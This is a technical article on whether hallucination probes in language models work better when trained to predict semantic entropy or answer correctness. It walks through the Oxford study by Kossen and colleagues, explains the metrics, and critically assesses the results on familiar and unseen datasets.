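# Semantic entropy or answer correctness as the training target for hallucination probes

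## The two kinds of probe and how they are scored

Large language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to catch them is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works fairly well, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question. A hallucination probe needs less computation because it works in a single pass. It is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while answering to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong.

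A hallucination probe can be trained to predict either correctness or semantic entropy. To train on correctness, researchers collect a model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and use the marks as labels. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question many times. Correctness is the more direct target, since users want to know about errors, not variation. However, Kossen, Han and colleagues at the University of Oxford argued in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that training on semantic entropy works better when the questions differ from those in the training data.

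### Hidden states and the classifier

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The larger Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. A twenty-token question therefore produces 640 vectors in Llama-2-7B, and a probe normally uses only one or a few of them.

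The usual choice of token is the last one, because a hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, and the last token has the most text before it. But there are two "last" tokens to choose from. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written anything, so a probe there can flag a risky question before the model spends any effort on answering it. At the last token of the answer, the hidden state also reflects what the model actually wrote. Kossen and colleagues test both positions. (They call the second one the "second last token", because a marker for the end of the text follows it.)

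Researchers choose which layer to probe mostly by trial and error. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that the last layer mainly helps predict the next token and that layers near the input mainly extract low-level features, so they tried five layers from the middle upwards. On OPT-6.7b, an older 32-layer model from Meta, their classifier reached 71% accuracy at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer. Later papers also search for the best layer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests six layers for most models and reports the best one, and *LUMOS* (2026) sweeps the layers and keeps the one that scores highest on a separate development set. The separate set matters because picking the best of many layers on the same data used for the reported score makes any probe look a little better than it is.

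The classifier itself is usually logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The language model's parameters stay fixed. A probe on one layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,097 numbers to fit, which an ordinary processor can do without a graphics card. The method is deliberately simple, so it can recover only information that is already available as a weighted sum of the hidden state.

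A semantic entropy probe and a correctness probe can share all of this setup. Kossen and colleagues, who call the correctness probe an "accuracy probe", fit the same logistic regression for both, and the important difference is in the labels.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A language model can word one answer in many ways, so the entropy over word sequences can be high even when the meaning is certain. For example, it would be high for a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although both give the user the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a three-step calculation that measures entropy over meanings instead.

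The first is to sample the model's answer to the same question $N$ times, typically ten, with some randomness in its choice of words. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The answers barely differ if the temperature is too low and become inaccurate if it is too high. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Kossen and colleagues sample at 1.

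The next step is to group the answers. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but the reverse is not true, so these are different answers. The check has to include the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement that could entail anything. A second, smaller language model trained to recognise entailment usually does the checking. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, then either adds the answer to a group or starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand to test the automatic check. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage.

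The last step is the entropy itself. If there are $K$ groups, and $p_k$ is the share of all samples that fall into group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose ten samples answer "What is the capital of Australia?" and six of them say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

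The entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If all ten samples are "Canberra", there is one group with a share of 1, and $H = 0$. If all ten are different, $H = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples. Ten samples of "Sydney" would also give $H = 0$, because the calculation doesn't take into account whether the answers are true.

The formula for $p_k$ in the Oxford paper by Kossen and colleagues divides the size of a group by the number of groups instead of the number of samples. In the example above, that would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33. The paper's text describes $p_k$ as the fraction of generations in the group, so the printed formula is presumably a slip. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) correctly divides by the number of samples.

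Counting samples simplifies the original method of Kuhn and colleagues, which adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to wordings with the same meaning. In their illustration, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings, and falls to 0.33 when the first two are grouped with a combined probability of 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the counting version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, for models whose probabilities are unavailable, and found that it performs about as well. The Oxford probes also use the counting version.

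Semantic entropy is an estimate that can be too low or too high. It can be too low because ten samples may miss some of the variation in the model's answers. A wrong answer that the model would give 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of them. It can be too high because grouping can split answers that a human would accept as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples said 1998 while others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and reported high entropy, although the model was not really uncertain.

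To get from entropy to training labels, Kossen and colleagues cut the scale in two. They pick the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the values on each side cluster as tightly as possible around their own average, in the sense of minimising

$$\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$ and the bars mark the averages of the low and high sides. Questions above the threshold get the label "high". Splitting the questions into two equal halves worked almost as well, so the details of the cut seem not to matter much. But "high" always means high relative to the questions in the training set, not high on some universal scale.

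Each training example pairs a hidden state with a label. The hidden state comes from one answer that the model generates by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token. The label comes from ten further sampled answers. These samples are needed only for training, and at test time the probe uses just the single hidden state. Sampled semantic entropy, the baseline that probes are meant to approach, takes more compute at test time because it requires ten new answers for every question.

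### Labels for correctness

A correctness label indicates whether one particular answer, normally the greedy one, matches a reference answer from the dataset. Researchers automate the matching because doing it by hand is impractical for datasets this large.

Answers of a few words are usually scored by their word overlap with a reference answer. Kossen and colleagues use the F1 score from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, as $2PR/(P+R)$. Farquhar and colleagues count a short answer as correct when this score exceeds 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "Canberra, Australia", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, so the answer passes. But the wrong answer "King Charles II" also passes,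 with an F1 of 0.67 against the reference "King Charles I". Kuhn and colleagues use a related measure, Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared by the two texts, and accept anything above 0.3.

Overlap is a poor measure of correctness once the model answers in full sentences. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has an F1 of only about 0.3 against the reference "Canberra", because most of its words are missing from the reference. For sentences, Farquhar and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues therefore show GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings and found GPT-4 the most reliable of those they tried.

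Correctness labels need a reference answer for every training question, but a developer could compute semantic entropy labels for any collection of questions, including ones that nobody has answered. Computing these labels takes ten extra generations per training question plus the entailment checks, and it only has to be done once.

### Where the labels disagree

An answer usually gets the same label under both targets, because models tend to vary more on questions they get wrong. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings among ten samples when the model's answer was wrong, and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the gap was much narrower, 1.77 against 1.27. These are averages, though, and a model can still be consistently wrong or vary on a question it gets right.

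| Samples | Answer | Semantic entropy label | Correctness label | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Right | Low (safe) | Right (safe) | Yes |
| Consistent | Wrong | Low (safe) | Wrong (risky) | No |
| Varied | Right | High (risky) | Right (safe) | No |
| Varied | Wrong | High (risky) | Wrong (risky) | Yes |

Farquhar and colleagues give examples of both kinds of agreement. Their model correctly said in every sample that fado is the national music of Portugal. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it named a different function each time, and its main answer did not match the reference answer, which is that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein.

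A wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample is a confident error, which might come from a common misconception in the training data. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that semantic entropy does not address these errors. They target only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer.

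The opposite disagreement occurs when the greedy answer is right but the samples vary. Sometimes the model is uncertain and its most likely answer happens to be correct. In other cases, the grouping is too strict, as with the BSkyB dates, or the question has many right answers, as with "Name a city in France".

If probes learned their targets perfectly, correctness would be the better target. A correctness probe would catch every error, while a semantic entropy probe would miss every confident error and raise false alarms on varied but correct answers. The argument for semantic entropy therefore depends on probes being imperfect. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, and so should be easier to find in the hidden states than agreement with an outside reference, which the model cannot access and which may contain mistakes. If that is right, a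 probe that predicts semantic entropy well could detect errors better than one that predicts correctness poorly, but this has to be tested.

### AUROC

Almost all the experiments use the same score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one.

Suppose a probe gives two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two right answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs. The wrong answer scores higher in three of them (0.9 against 0.7, 0.9 against 0.2, and 0.6 against 0.2) and lower in one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a probe that scores every wrong answer above every right one gets 1.

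A semantic entropy probe's risk score is its predicted probability of high entropy, and a correctness probe's is its predicted probability that the answer is wrong. Both are scored by AUROC on how well they separate wrong answers from right ones, although only the correctness probe was trained to do this. Papers on semantic entropy probes also report a second AUROC, for how well the probe predicts the high and low entropy labels it was trained on. This second AUROC is easy to confuse with the first, and it can be high without showing much about how well the probe detects wrong answers.

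An invented example shows how much accuracy a probe can lose when it is trained on semantic entropy but scored on correctness. Suppose 50 answers are wrong, 40 with varied samples and 10 that are confident errors, and 50 are right, 40 with consistent samples and 10 with varied ones. A probe that reproduces the high and low entropy labels perfectly orders 1,600 of the 2,500 wrong-right pairs correctly, ties on 800 and gets 100 backwards. Its AUROC is 0.8, and further training on those labels would not raise it. Correctness labels do not impose this limit, but a probe trained on them still has to exceed 0.8 in practice to do better.

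AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether answers with a stated risk of 30% are wrong about 30% of the time. It also does not depend on how common errors are. If only one answer in fifty is wrong, a probe with a respectable AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms.

A probe can be tested in-distribution, on held-out questions from its training dataset, or in a transfer test, on a dataset it never trained on. The choice matters because a probe can do well in-distribution by exploiting quirks of one dataset, such as the model's tendency to fail on a particular subject, and a transfer test exposes this.

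### Origins of the two targets

Training a predictor of a model's own correctness goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, marked each one by string comparison, and trained a model to predict the fraction that were right. The prediction came from an extra output at the last token of the question, before the model generated an answer. They retrained the entire language model along with this output, so it was not a probe in the strict sense.

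The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions. When trained only on trivia, it scored 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing the last word of a passage. Those scores rose to 0.881 and 0.853 when the training data included these tasks. The difficulty with transfer was thus visible from the start, but it varied by task, and the version trained only on trivia scored 0.928 on arithmetic. Its probabilities on arithmetic were still poor, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) of 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic as well.

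Azaria and Mitchell trained only a classifier on the language model's hidden states, not the model itself, so their classifier is a probe, though it is a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a logistic regression. They built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. The average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Their main labels differ slightly from the correctness labels above because they mark whether a prepared statement is true, not whether the model answered a question correctly. The results are still evidence that hidden states contain information related to truth that is not specific to one topic, at least for statements as simple and uniform as these.

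Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy as a method that needs no labels, citing the poor transfer of supervised predictors as a motivation. With OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues extended the work in *Nature* to newer models and more datasets, and compared semantic entropy with several methods, including a correctness probe that used logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. Across 30 combinations of model and task, sampled semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and the correctness probe 0.687, but sampling required ten extra answers for every question and the probe required none. Kossen and colleagues, from the same Oxford group, kept the probe but trained it to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

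## The Oxford comparison on familiar datasets

Kossen and colleagues presented their probes as a poster at an ICML workshop in the summer of 2024. Theirs appears to be the first study to train semantic entropy probes and correctness probes on the same models and questions and score both on how well they detect errors. Its main claim is about unseen datasets, but this section starts with the in-distribution results because they show whether hidden states hold enough information about semantic entropy for a probe to use, and how the two targets compare when the test questions are similar to the training questions.

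### Models, questions and prompts

The questions come from four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and SQuAD (questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia). The prompts leave out the paragraphs, so the models have to answer the SQuAD questions from memory. This is probably why every model does worst on SQuAD. Llama-2-7B, for instance, gets 23.5% of the SQuAD questions right, compared with 64.8% of the TriviaQA questions.

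Kossen and colleagues test five models: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, and Meta's Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by the standards of 2026. The researchers prompt every model except Llama-3-70B for short answers, giving five worked examples. They also prompt Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, without examples, to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". Llama-2-70B does both, so there are six combinations of model and answer length. Short answers average about 15 characters and sentences about 100.

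The study's tables give each model's family and size, but not whether it was a base version, which only continues text, or a chat version, which is further trained to follow instructions. This matters because chat training can change how much a model's answers vary. The Oxford group's earlier code, for the *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues, supports both versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, so it doesn't show which the study used. The sentence prompt is a bare instruction, which would suit a chat model better, but this is only weak evidence that the study used chat models.

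Kossen and colleagues measure semantic entropy by sampling ten answers per question at temperature 1. They limit each token to the 50 most likely options, and within those to the smallest group of top options that holds 90% of the probability. These common default settings exclude the rarest answers, so the measured entropy is a little lower than with unrestricted sampling. To check for entailment, they use DeBERTa-Large, a small language model they run locally, for short answers and GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers.

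For both targets, each probe trains on 2,000 examples for short answers or 1,000 for sentences. For the main comparison, the researchers concatenate the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which gives an input of 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B and 40,960 for the 70-billion-parameter models. These inputs have many times more numbers than there are training examples. With so many weights, a logistic regression can usually fit its training labels perfectly in many different ways, and the penalty on large weights determines which fit results.

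For each target, the researchers chose the five neighbouring layers that scored best in-distribution. If they chose them using the same questions as for the reported scores, both probes' in-distribution scores would be slightly too high, but neither probe would have a clear advantage.

One difference in how the probes were trained does favour semantic entropy. For Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers, the researchers trained the semantic entropy probe without the questions whose entropy fell between the 55th and 80th percentiles, to give a clearer contrast between high and low entropy. They report that this filter helped the semantic entropy probe mildly but did not help the correctness probe, so they trained the correctness probe on the full data. They found no need for the filter with Llama-3-70B.

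### Cutting entropy into two classes

Semantic entropy is a number, so a probe could in principle learn to predict its value. The Oxford probes learn only whether it is high or low. This gives the entropy and correctness probes the same kind of two-class problem, but the entropy labels no longer distinguish a question whose sampled answers vary moderately from one where every sample gives a different answer.

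The threshold goes where the squared distances from each group's average are smallest. Suppose six training questions have these entropies, in nats:

$$0,\quad 0,\quad 0.33,\quad 0.50,\quad 1.61,\quad 2.03$$

Each question has ten sampled answers. All ten agree on each of the first two questions. The answers split nine to one on the third question and eight to two on the fourth. On the fifth they form five pairs, and on the sixth they form two pairs, with six answers that match no other.

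Cutting after the fourth question gives a low group averaging 0.21 and a high group averaging 1.82, and the squared distances from those averages add up to about 0.27. Cutting the questions into equal halves gives averages of 0.11 and 1.38 and a total of about 1.32, almost all of it from grouping 0.50 with 1.61 and 2.03. No other cut gives a smaller total than the first, so the rule uses it and labels a third of the questions "high".

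Kossen and colleagues tested the equal-halves rule on sentence answers from Llama-2-70B. They also tried soft labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a plain high or low. They computed these with a sigmoid function centred on the threshold, so a question just above the threshold would get a label slightly over 0.5 and a question far above it would get a higher one. Soft labels should have preserved some of the information that the cut discards, but they brought no improvement in early experiments. A likely explanation is that ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, so the finer differences between questions are partly noise.

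### Predicting entropy from hidden states

The semantic entropy probes predicted their training target well. At the last token of a short answer, they distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Scores generally rose towards the later layers. With sentence answers, they more often peaked in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the last layers' role in predicting the next token, which is often part of the answer's content in a short answer but more often a matter of grammar or wording in a sentence.

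In a test with Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the researchers also compared hidden states with two other sets of internal values, the residual stream and the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately). Hidden states gave consistently better predictions.

Probes at the last token of the question did only slightly worse than probes at the end of the answer. A probe at the last question token runs before the model has generated an answer, so it must be detecting something about the question, or about the model's state after reading it.

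Part of this success may have a trivial explanation. On BioASQ, for example, probes on Llama-2-7B scored very high even at early layers, where the model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues noticed that BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions. These tend to have low entropy, since with only two possible answers the entropy can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For a fairly weak model, most of the other questions have high entropy, so a probe can do well just by recognising the yes-no format.

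A hypothetical example shows how well a probe could score with this shortcut. Suppose 100 questions include 40 yes-no questions, all with low entropy, and 60 open questions, of which 50 have high entropy and 10 have low. A probe that detects only the format gives every open question the same score and every yes-no question a lower one. Of the 2,500 pairs of a high-entropy and a low-entropy question, it orders 2,000 correctly and ties on the other 500. Its AUROC is therefore 0.9, even though it cannot tell which open questions have high entropy.

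The other three datasets don't have this particular problem, and the probes predict entropy there too. But the BioASQ case is a reason not to treat a high score as proof that the model represents its own uncertainty, because a question's format or subject can also predict entropy.

Predicting entropy was generally easier than predicting correctness. When Kossen and colleagues scored each probe on its own target for the four models with short answers, the semantic entropy probes had clearly higher AUROCs. They suggest that semantic entropy is easier to find in hidden states because it is a property of the model itself, and they take this result as evidence.

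That fits the data, but there are other possible reasons for the gap. Word-overlap scoring mislabels some answers, and a probe can't learn to predict random labelling mistakes. The yes-no shortcut raises the entropy scores on BioASQ. The threshold rule might also help, since it tends to put the cut where few questions lie near the border, and the cut for correctness labels can't be chosen this way. This effect is probably minor, because splitting the questions into equal halves worked nearly as well. Even if entropy is easier to predict, that is only useful if it also tracks errors closely enough, and comparing each probe on its own target can't show whether it does.

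### Adding a passage to the question

To check that the probes respond to uncertainty and not to some accidental feature of the questions, Kossen and colleagues changed the model's uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage from which the answer is easy to find. They normally leave the passage out because it makes the task too easy, but in this test they gave Llama-2-7B each question both with the passage before it and without. None of the prompts used to train the probe included a passage.

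The passage made the model much more certain. Its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. The probe's predicted probabilities of high entropy clustered around 0.9 without the passage and shifted downwards with it. A probe that had learned only which subjects are difficult should not have changed its predictions, because the subject of each question stayed the same.

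The starting accuracy of 26% is odd, though, because the paper's own table gives 64.8% for the same model and dataset with short answers and no passage. The prompts may explain the difference. The standard short-answer prompt includes an instruction to be brief and five worked examples, while the template printed for the passage test has only the passage and the question. Without an instruction or examples, a model is likely to write longer, less focused answers, which would lower its word-overlap score and make its samples vary more. An entropy of 1.84 corresponds to answers spread evenly over about six meanings, which is a lot for a model that gets two-thirds of the questions right.

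But the researchers may have kept the rest of the standard prompt, since the description of the test mentions only adding the passage before the question. In that case, the low accuracy has no obvious cause. Either way, the model in this test was much less certain at the start than the model in the main experiments, so the size of the change may not carry over to the standard set-up, though its direction is still informative.

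The test also does little to show which target is better, because the passage changed entropy and correctness together. A correctness probe might have responded the same way, but the researchers report the test only for the semantic entropy probe. A passage that confidently stated a wrong answer would separate entropy from correctness. If the model adopted that answer, its samples would agree on it, so a semantic entropy probe should give a lower risk score and a good correctness probe should give a higher one.

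### Detecting errors

Users most need to know how well each probe separates wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the difference in AUROC between the two probes on held-out questions from the training dataset, averaged over datasets. Differences are in hundredths, so +2.8 would mean 0.778 against 0.750, and positive numbers favour the semantic entropy probe. The number after ± is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. The last two columns show the five layers each probe used.

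| Model | Answers | Difference in AUROC (hundredths) | Layers for semantic entropy | Layers for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | 28–32 of 32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | 21–25 of 32 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | 28–32 of 32 | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | 76–80 of 80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B | Sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | 74–78 of 80 | 76–80 |
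| Llama-3-70B | Sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | 76–80 of 80 | 31–35 |

Kossen and colleagues conclude that the two probes perform similarly on familiar data, and the numbers support this. Each average covers only four datasets, so a difference has to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% test, and none of the six differences is that large. Three are smaller than their standard error. The other three are between about 1.9 and 2.6 standard errors from zero, which would be suggestive in a large sample.

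The semantic entropy probe is ahead in three of the four comparisons with short answers and behind in both with sentences. The two settings differ in too many ways besides answer length to conclude that entropy is the better target for short answers and correctness for longer ones. The sentence experiments use half as many training examples and only the largest models, and they judge correctness with GPT-4 or GPT-4o instead of by word overlap. Llama-2-70B is the only model in both settings, and its result for sentences is the least certain of all. The average gap between the probes there is −1.9, with a standard error of 7.5 over four datasets. That implies a standard deviation of about 15, so the gap must have differed greatly from one dataset to another.

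For Llama-2-7B, the correctness probe outperforms the semantic entropy probe at most individual layers on every dataset except NQ Open. Its lead almost disappears in the table, where each probe uses its five best layers. Comparing the two targets at a single middle layer could therefore give a different result from comparing them near the output.

In some models, the layers that best predict correctness are far from those that best predict semantic entropy. In Llama-3-70B, correctness was easiest to predict from layers 31 to 35, less than halfway through the network, and semantic entropy from the last five layers. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have a similar gap, but Phi-3 Mini and Llama-2-70B do not. A choice of layers based on small differences in score could also easily change with another set of questions.

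Both kinds of probe predicted errors and entropy about as well from the end of the question as from the end of the answer, at least when answers were short. A probe that reads only the question can't identify the answer the model will give, but it can estimate how likely the model is to be wrong on that kind of question. The similar scores suggest that much of what both probes detect on familiar data is the question's difficulty, and that access to the answer adds little.

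A tie is a better result for semantic entropy than it may seem, because the correctness probe trains on the same kind of label that the test uses. The semantic entropy probe never sees a reference answer and can't be expected to catch confident errors. If the two still tie, the correctness probe must have a disadvantage of about the same size, perhaps noisy labels or too few training examples for so many inputs.

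Those losses may not be permanent. Kossen and colleagues expect larger training sets to improve semantic entropy probes. But more data might also improve a correctness probe, and could improve it more, because its training target doesn't limit how high it can score. The tie holds for a simple classifier trained on one or two thousand examples.

The better target may also depend on the dataset. On MedicalQA, a set of medical questions, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports average AUROCs over several models of 0.659 for a correctness probe and 0.610 for a semantic entropy probe. The correctness probe's lead of 0.049 is larger than any average difference in the Oxford table. But this is only one dataset, and every method in the paper did poorly on it.

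Kossen and colleagues also claim that semantic entropy probes may be the best unsupervised way to detect hallucinations even on familiar data, where "unsupervised" means that the probe is trained without being told which answers are right. Their cautious wording seems right. The claim must be restricted to methods that need only one pass, because sampled semantic entropy is also unsupervised and does better than the probes. Among single-pass methods, they cite published problems with other unsupervised probes.

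### What the labels cost

If the two probes detect errors about equally well, the work needed to produce their labels becomes a reason to choose one over the other. Semantic entropy with ten extra answers per question requires 20,000 extra generations for 2,000 questions.

The answers then have to be grouped, and the number of comparisons depends on how much they vary. If all ten agree, each new answer is compared with a single group, for nine comparisons. If all ten differ, the second answer is compared with one group, the third with two, and so on, for 45 comparisons. Each comparison can take two entailment checks, one in each direction. If every comparison takes both, that makes 18 to 90 checks per question, or 36,000 to 180,000 for 2,000 questions.

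The checks are affordable for short answers, because DeBERTa-Large is small and free to run. They cost more for sentence answers, because they go to GPT-3.5, a commercial model. By the same count, 1,000 questions could take 18,000 to 90,000 requests, whereas correctness labels need only one GPT-4 request per question. Each GPT-4 request costs more, but far fewer are needed. Using five samples instead of ten would require only four to ten comparisons per question, but the estimate would be rougher.

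The total computing time and fees are still modest by the standards of the field. Kossen and colleagues estimate that all the results in their paper took about 300 GPU hours and 310 CPU hours. The 70-billion-parameter models needed two high-end GPUs to run. Each run of the earlier code from Farquhar and colleagues incurs roughly 5 to 30 dollars in OpenAI fees, according to its instructions.

Correctness labels cost almost nothing in this study because all four datasets come with reference answers. Word overlap is free to compute, and only the sentence-length answers need a paid judge. But a developer who wants a probe for questions without reference answers, such as customer support questions, needs an expert to write or check an answer for each one. If that takes two minutes per question, 2,000 questions take about 67 hours of expert time. Generating ten extra answers per question would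 almost certainly be cheaper.

Correctness labels are also harder to collect when the model is good, because it makes few errors to learn from. Llama-3-70B gets 88.5% of TriviaQA right when it answers in sentences, so 1,000 questions yield only about 115 wrong answers. A developer who wanted 500 would need more than 4,300 questions, each with a reference answer. Entropy labels avoid this shortage, since splitting the entropy scores into equal halves always gives as many high labels as low ones. But on easy questions, "high" may mean only that two or three samples out of ten disagreed, and many of the answers labeled high will be right.

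The study did not test the largest potential reduction in labeling effort. Semantic entropy labels require only questions, and Kossen and colleagues suggest generating these with another language model or using ordinary text from a model's training data. A semantic entropy probe could then train on far more examples than anyone could label for correctness. In their comparison, both probes had training sets of the same size from established datasets, so the semantic entropy probe did not benefit from having labels that are easier to produce.

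## The Oxford comparison on unseen datasets and against sampling

The questions people ask a deployed model rarely match those in a probe's training set, so Kossen and colleagues treat transfer to unseen datasets as the more realistic test. The two targets also differ much more clearly on this test than on familiar data. On datasets that neither probe had trained on, the semantic entropy probe detected errors better than the correctness probe for every model and answer length in the study.

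### The size of the lead

The table gives the semantic entropy probe's average lead in points (hundredths of AUROC), with standard errors for the unseen datasets. The shift is the difference between the two leads. The last column shows how many of one probe's five layers the other also used.

| Model | Answers | Lead on unseen datasets | Lead on familiar datasets | Shift | Layers in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
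| Mistral-7B | Short | +10.5 ± 3.5 | +2.8 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | +9.9 ± 2.9 | +2.1 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | +7.7 ± 1.3 | −0.5 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | +7.9 ± 3.0 | +1.3 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Llama-2-70B | Sentence | +2.2 ± 0.4 | −1.9 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Llama-3-70B | Sentence | +6.2 ± 1.9 | −2.0 | 8.2 | 0 |

The paper gives the differences between the probes' scores as numbers but shows the scores themselves only in charts. A difference alone doesn't show how good either probe is, since a ten-point lead could mean 0.75 against 0.65 or 0.60 against 0.50.

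Four of the six leads exceed the roughly 3.2 standard errors needed to pass the 5% test, while none of the differences on familiar data did. Mistral-7B falls just short at 3.0, and Llama-2-70B with short answers is at 2.6. The six results all come from the same four datasets, so they are not independent, but it is unlikely that all of them would be this far in one direction by chance.

In two of the rows, the standard error is small enough that the semantic entropy probe must have led on all four datasets. With Llama-2-7B, its lead averages 7.7 points with a standard error of 1.3, so its lead on any one dataset can't be much below 3. With Llama-2-70B's sentences, its smallest lead could be less than a point.

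Moving from familiar to unseen datasets shifted the comparison towards semantic entropy by 6.6 to 8.2 points in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama-2-70B with sentences, whose difference on familiar data was very uncertain, with a standard error of 7.5. Most of semantic entropy's lead on unseen datasets was therefore absent on familiar data, so something about the change of dataset hurts correctness probes more.

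### One training dataset or three

For the table, the researchers used a strict form of transfer, training each probe on a single dataset and testing it on the other three. The BioASQ score, for example, is the average score of three probes, one trained on TriviaQA, one on NQ Open and one on SQuAD.

The four datasets give twelve combinations of training and test data, and BioASQ is the training or test set in six of them. It is also the only dataset on a specialist subject and the only one with many yes-no questions. Kossen and colleagues note that the gap between the probes was particularly large on BioASQ for Llama-2-7B. The average lead might therefore have been smaller if the comparison had used only the three general-knowledge datasets.

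The paper also plots transfer scores layer by layer for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. According to the captions, these probes were trained on three datasets together and tested on the fourth. But the main text describes the Llama-2-7B probes as trained on one dataset, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

Training a probe on one dataset tests how well it generalises from a narrow sample, where nothing discourages it from relying on that dataset's quirks. Training on three is closer to what a sensible developer with several labelled datasets would do. A cue that predicts errors in only one of the three would get less weight, which should help whichever probe depends more on such cues.

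But pooling datasets also creates a shortcut. Llama-2-7B gets 64.8% of TriviaQA right and only 23.5% of SQuAD. Suppose a probe trains on equal numbers of questions from both and learns only to recognise which dataset a question came from. About 68% of the wrong answers come from SQuAD, compared with 27% of the right ones, so the probe would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the mixture. It would score 0.5 within either dataset, and the cue might be useless on a new one.

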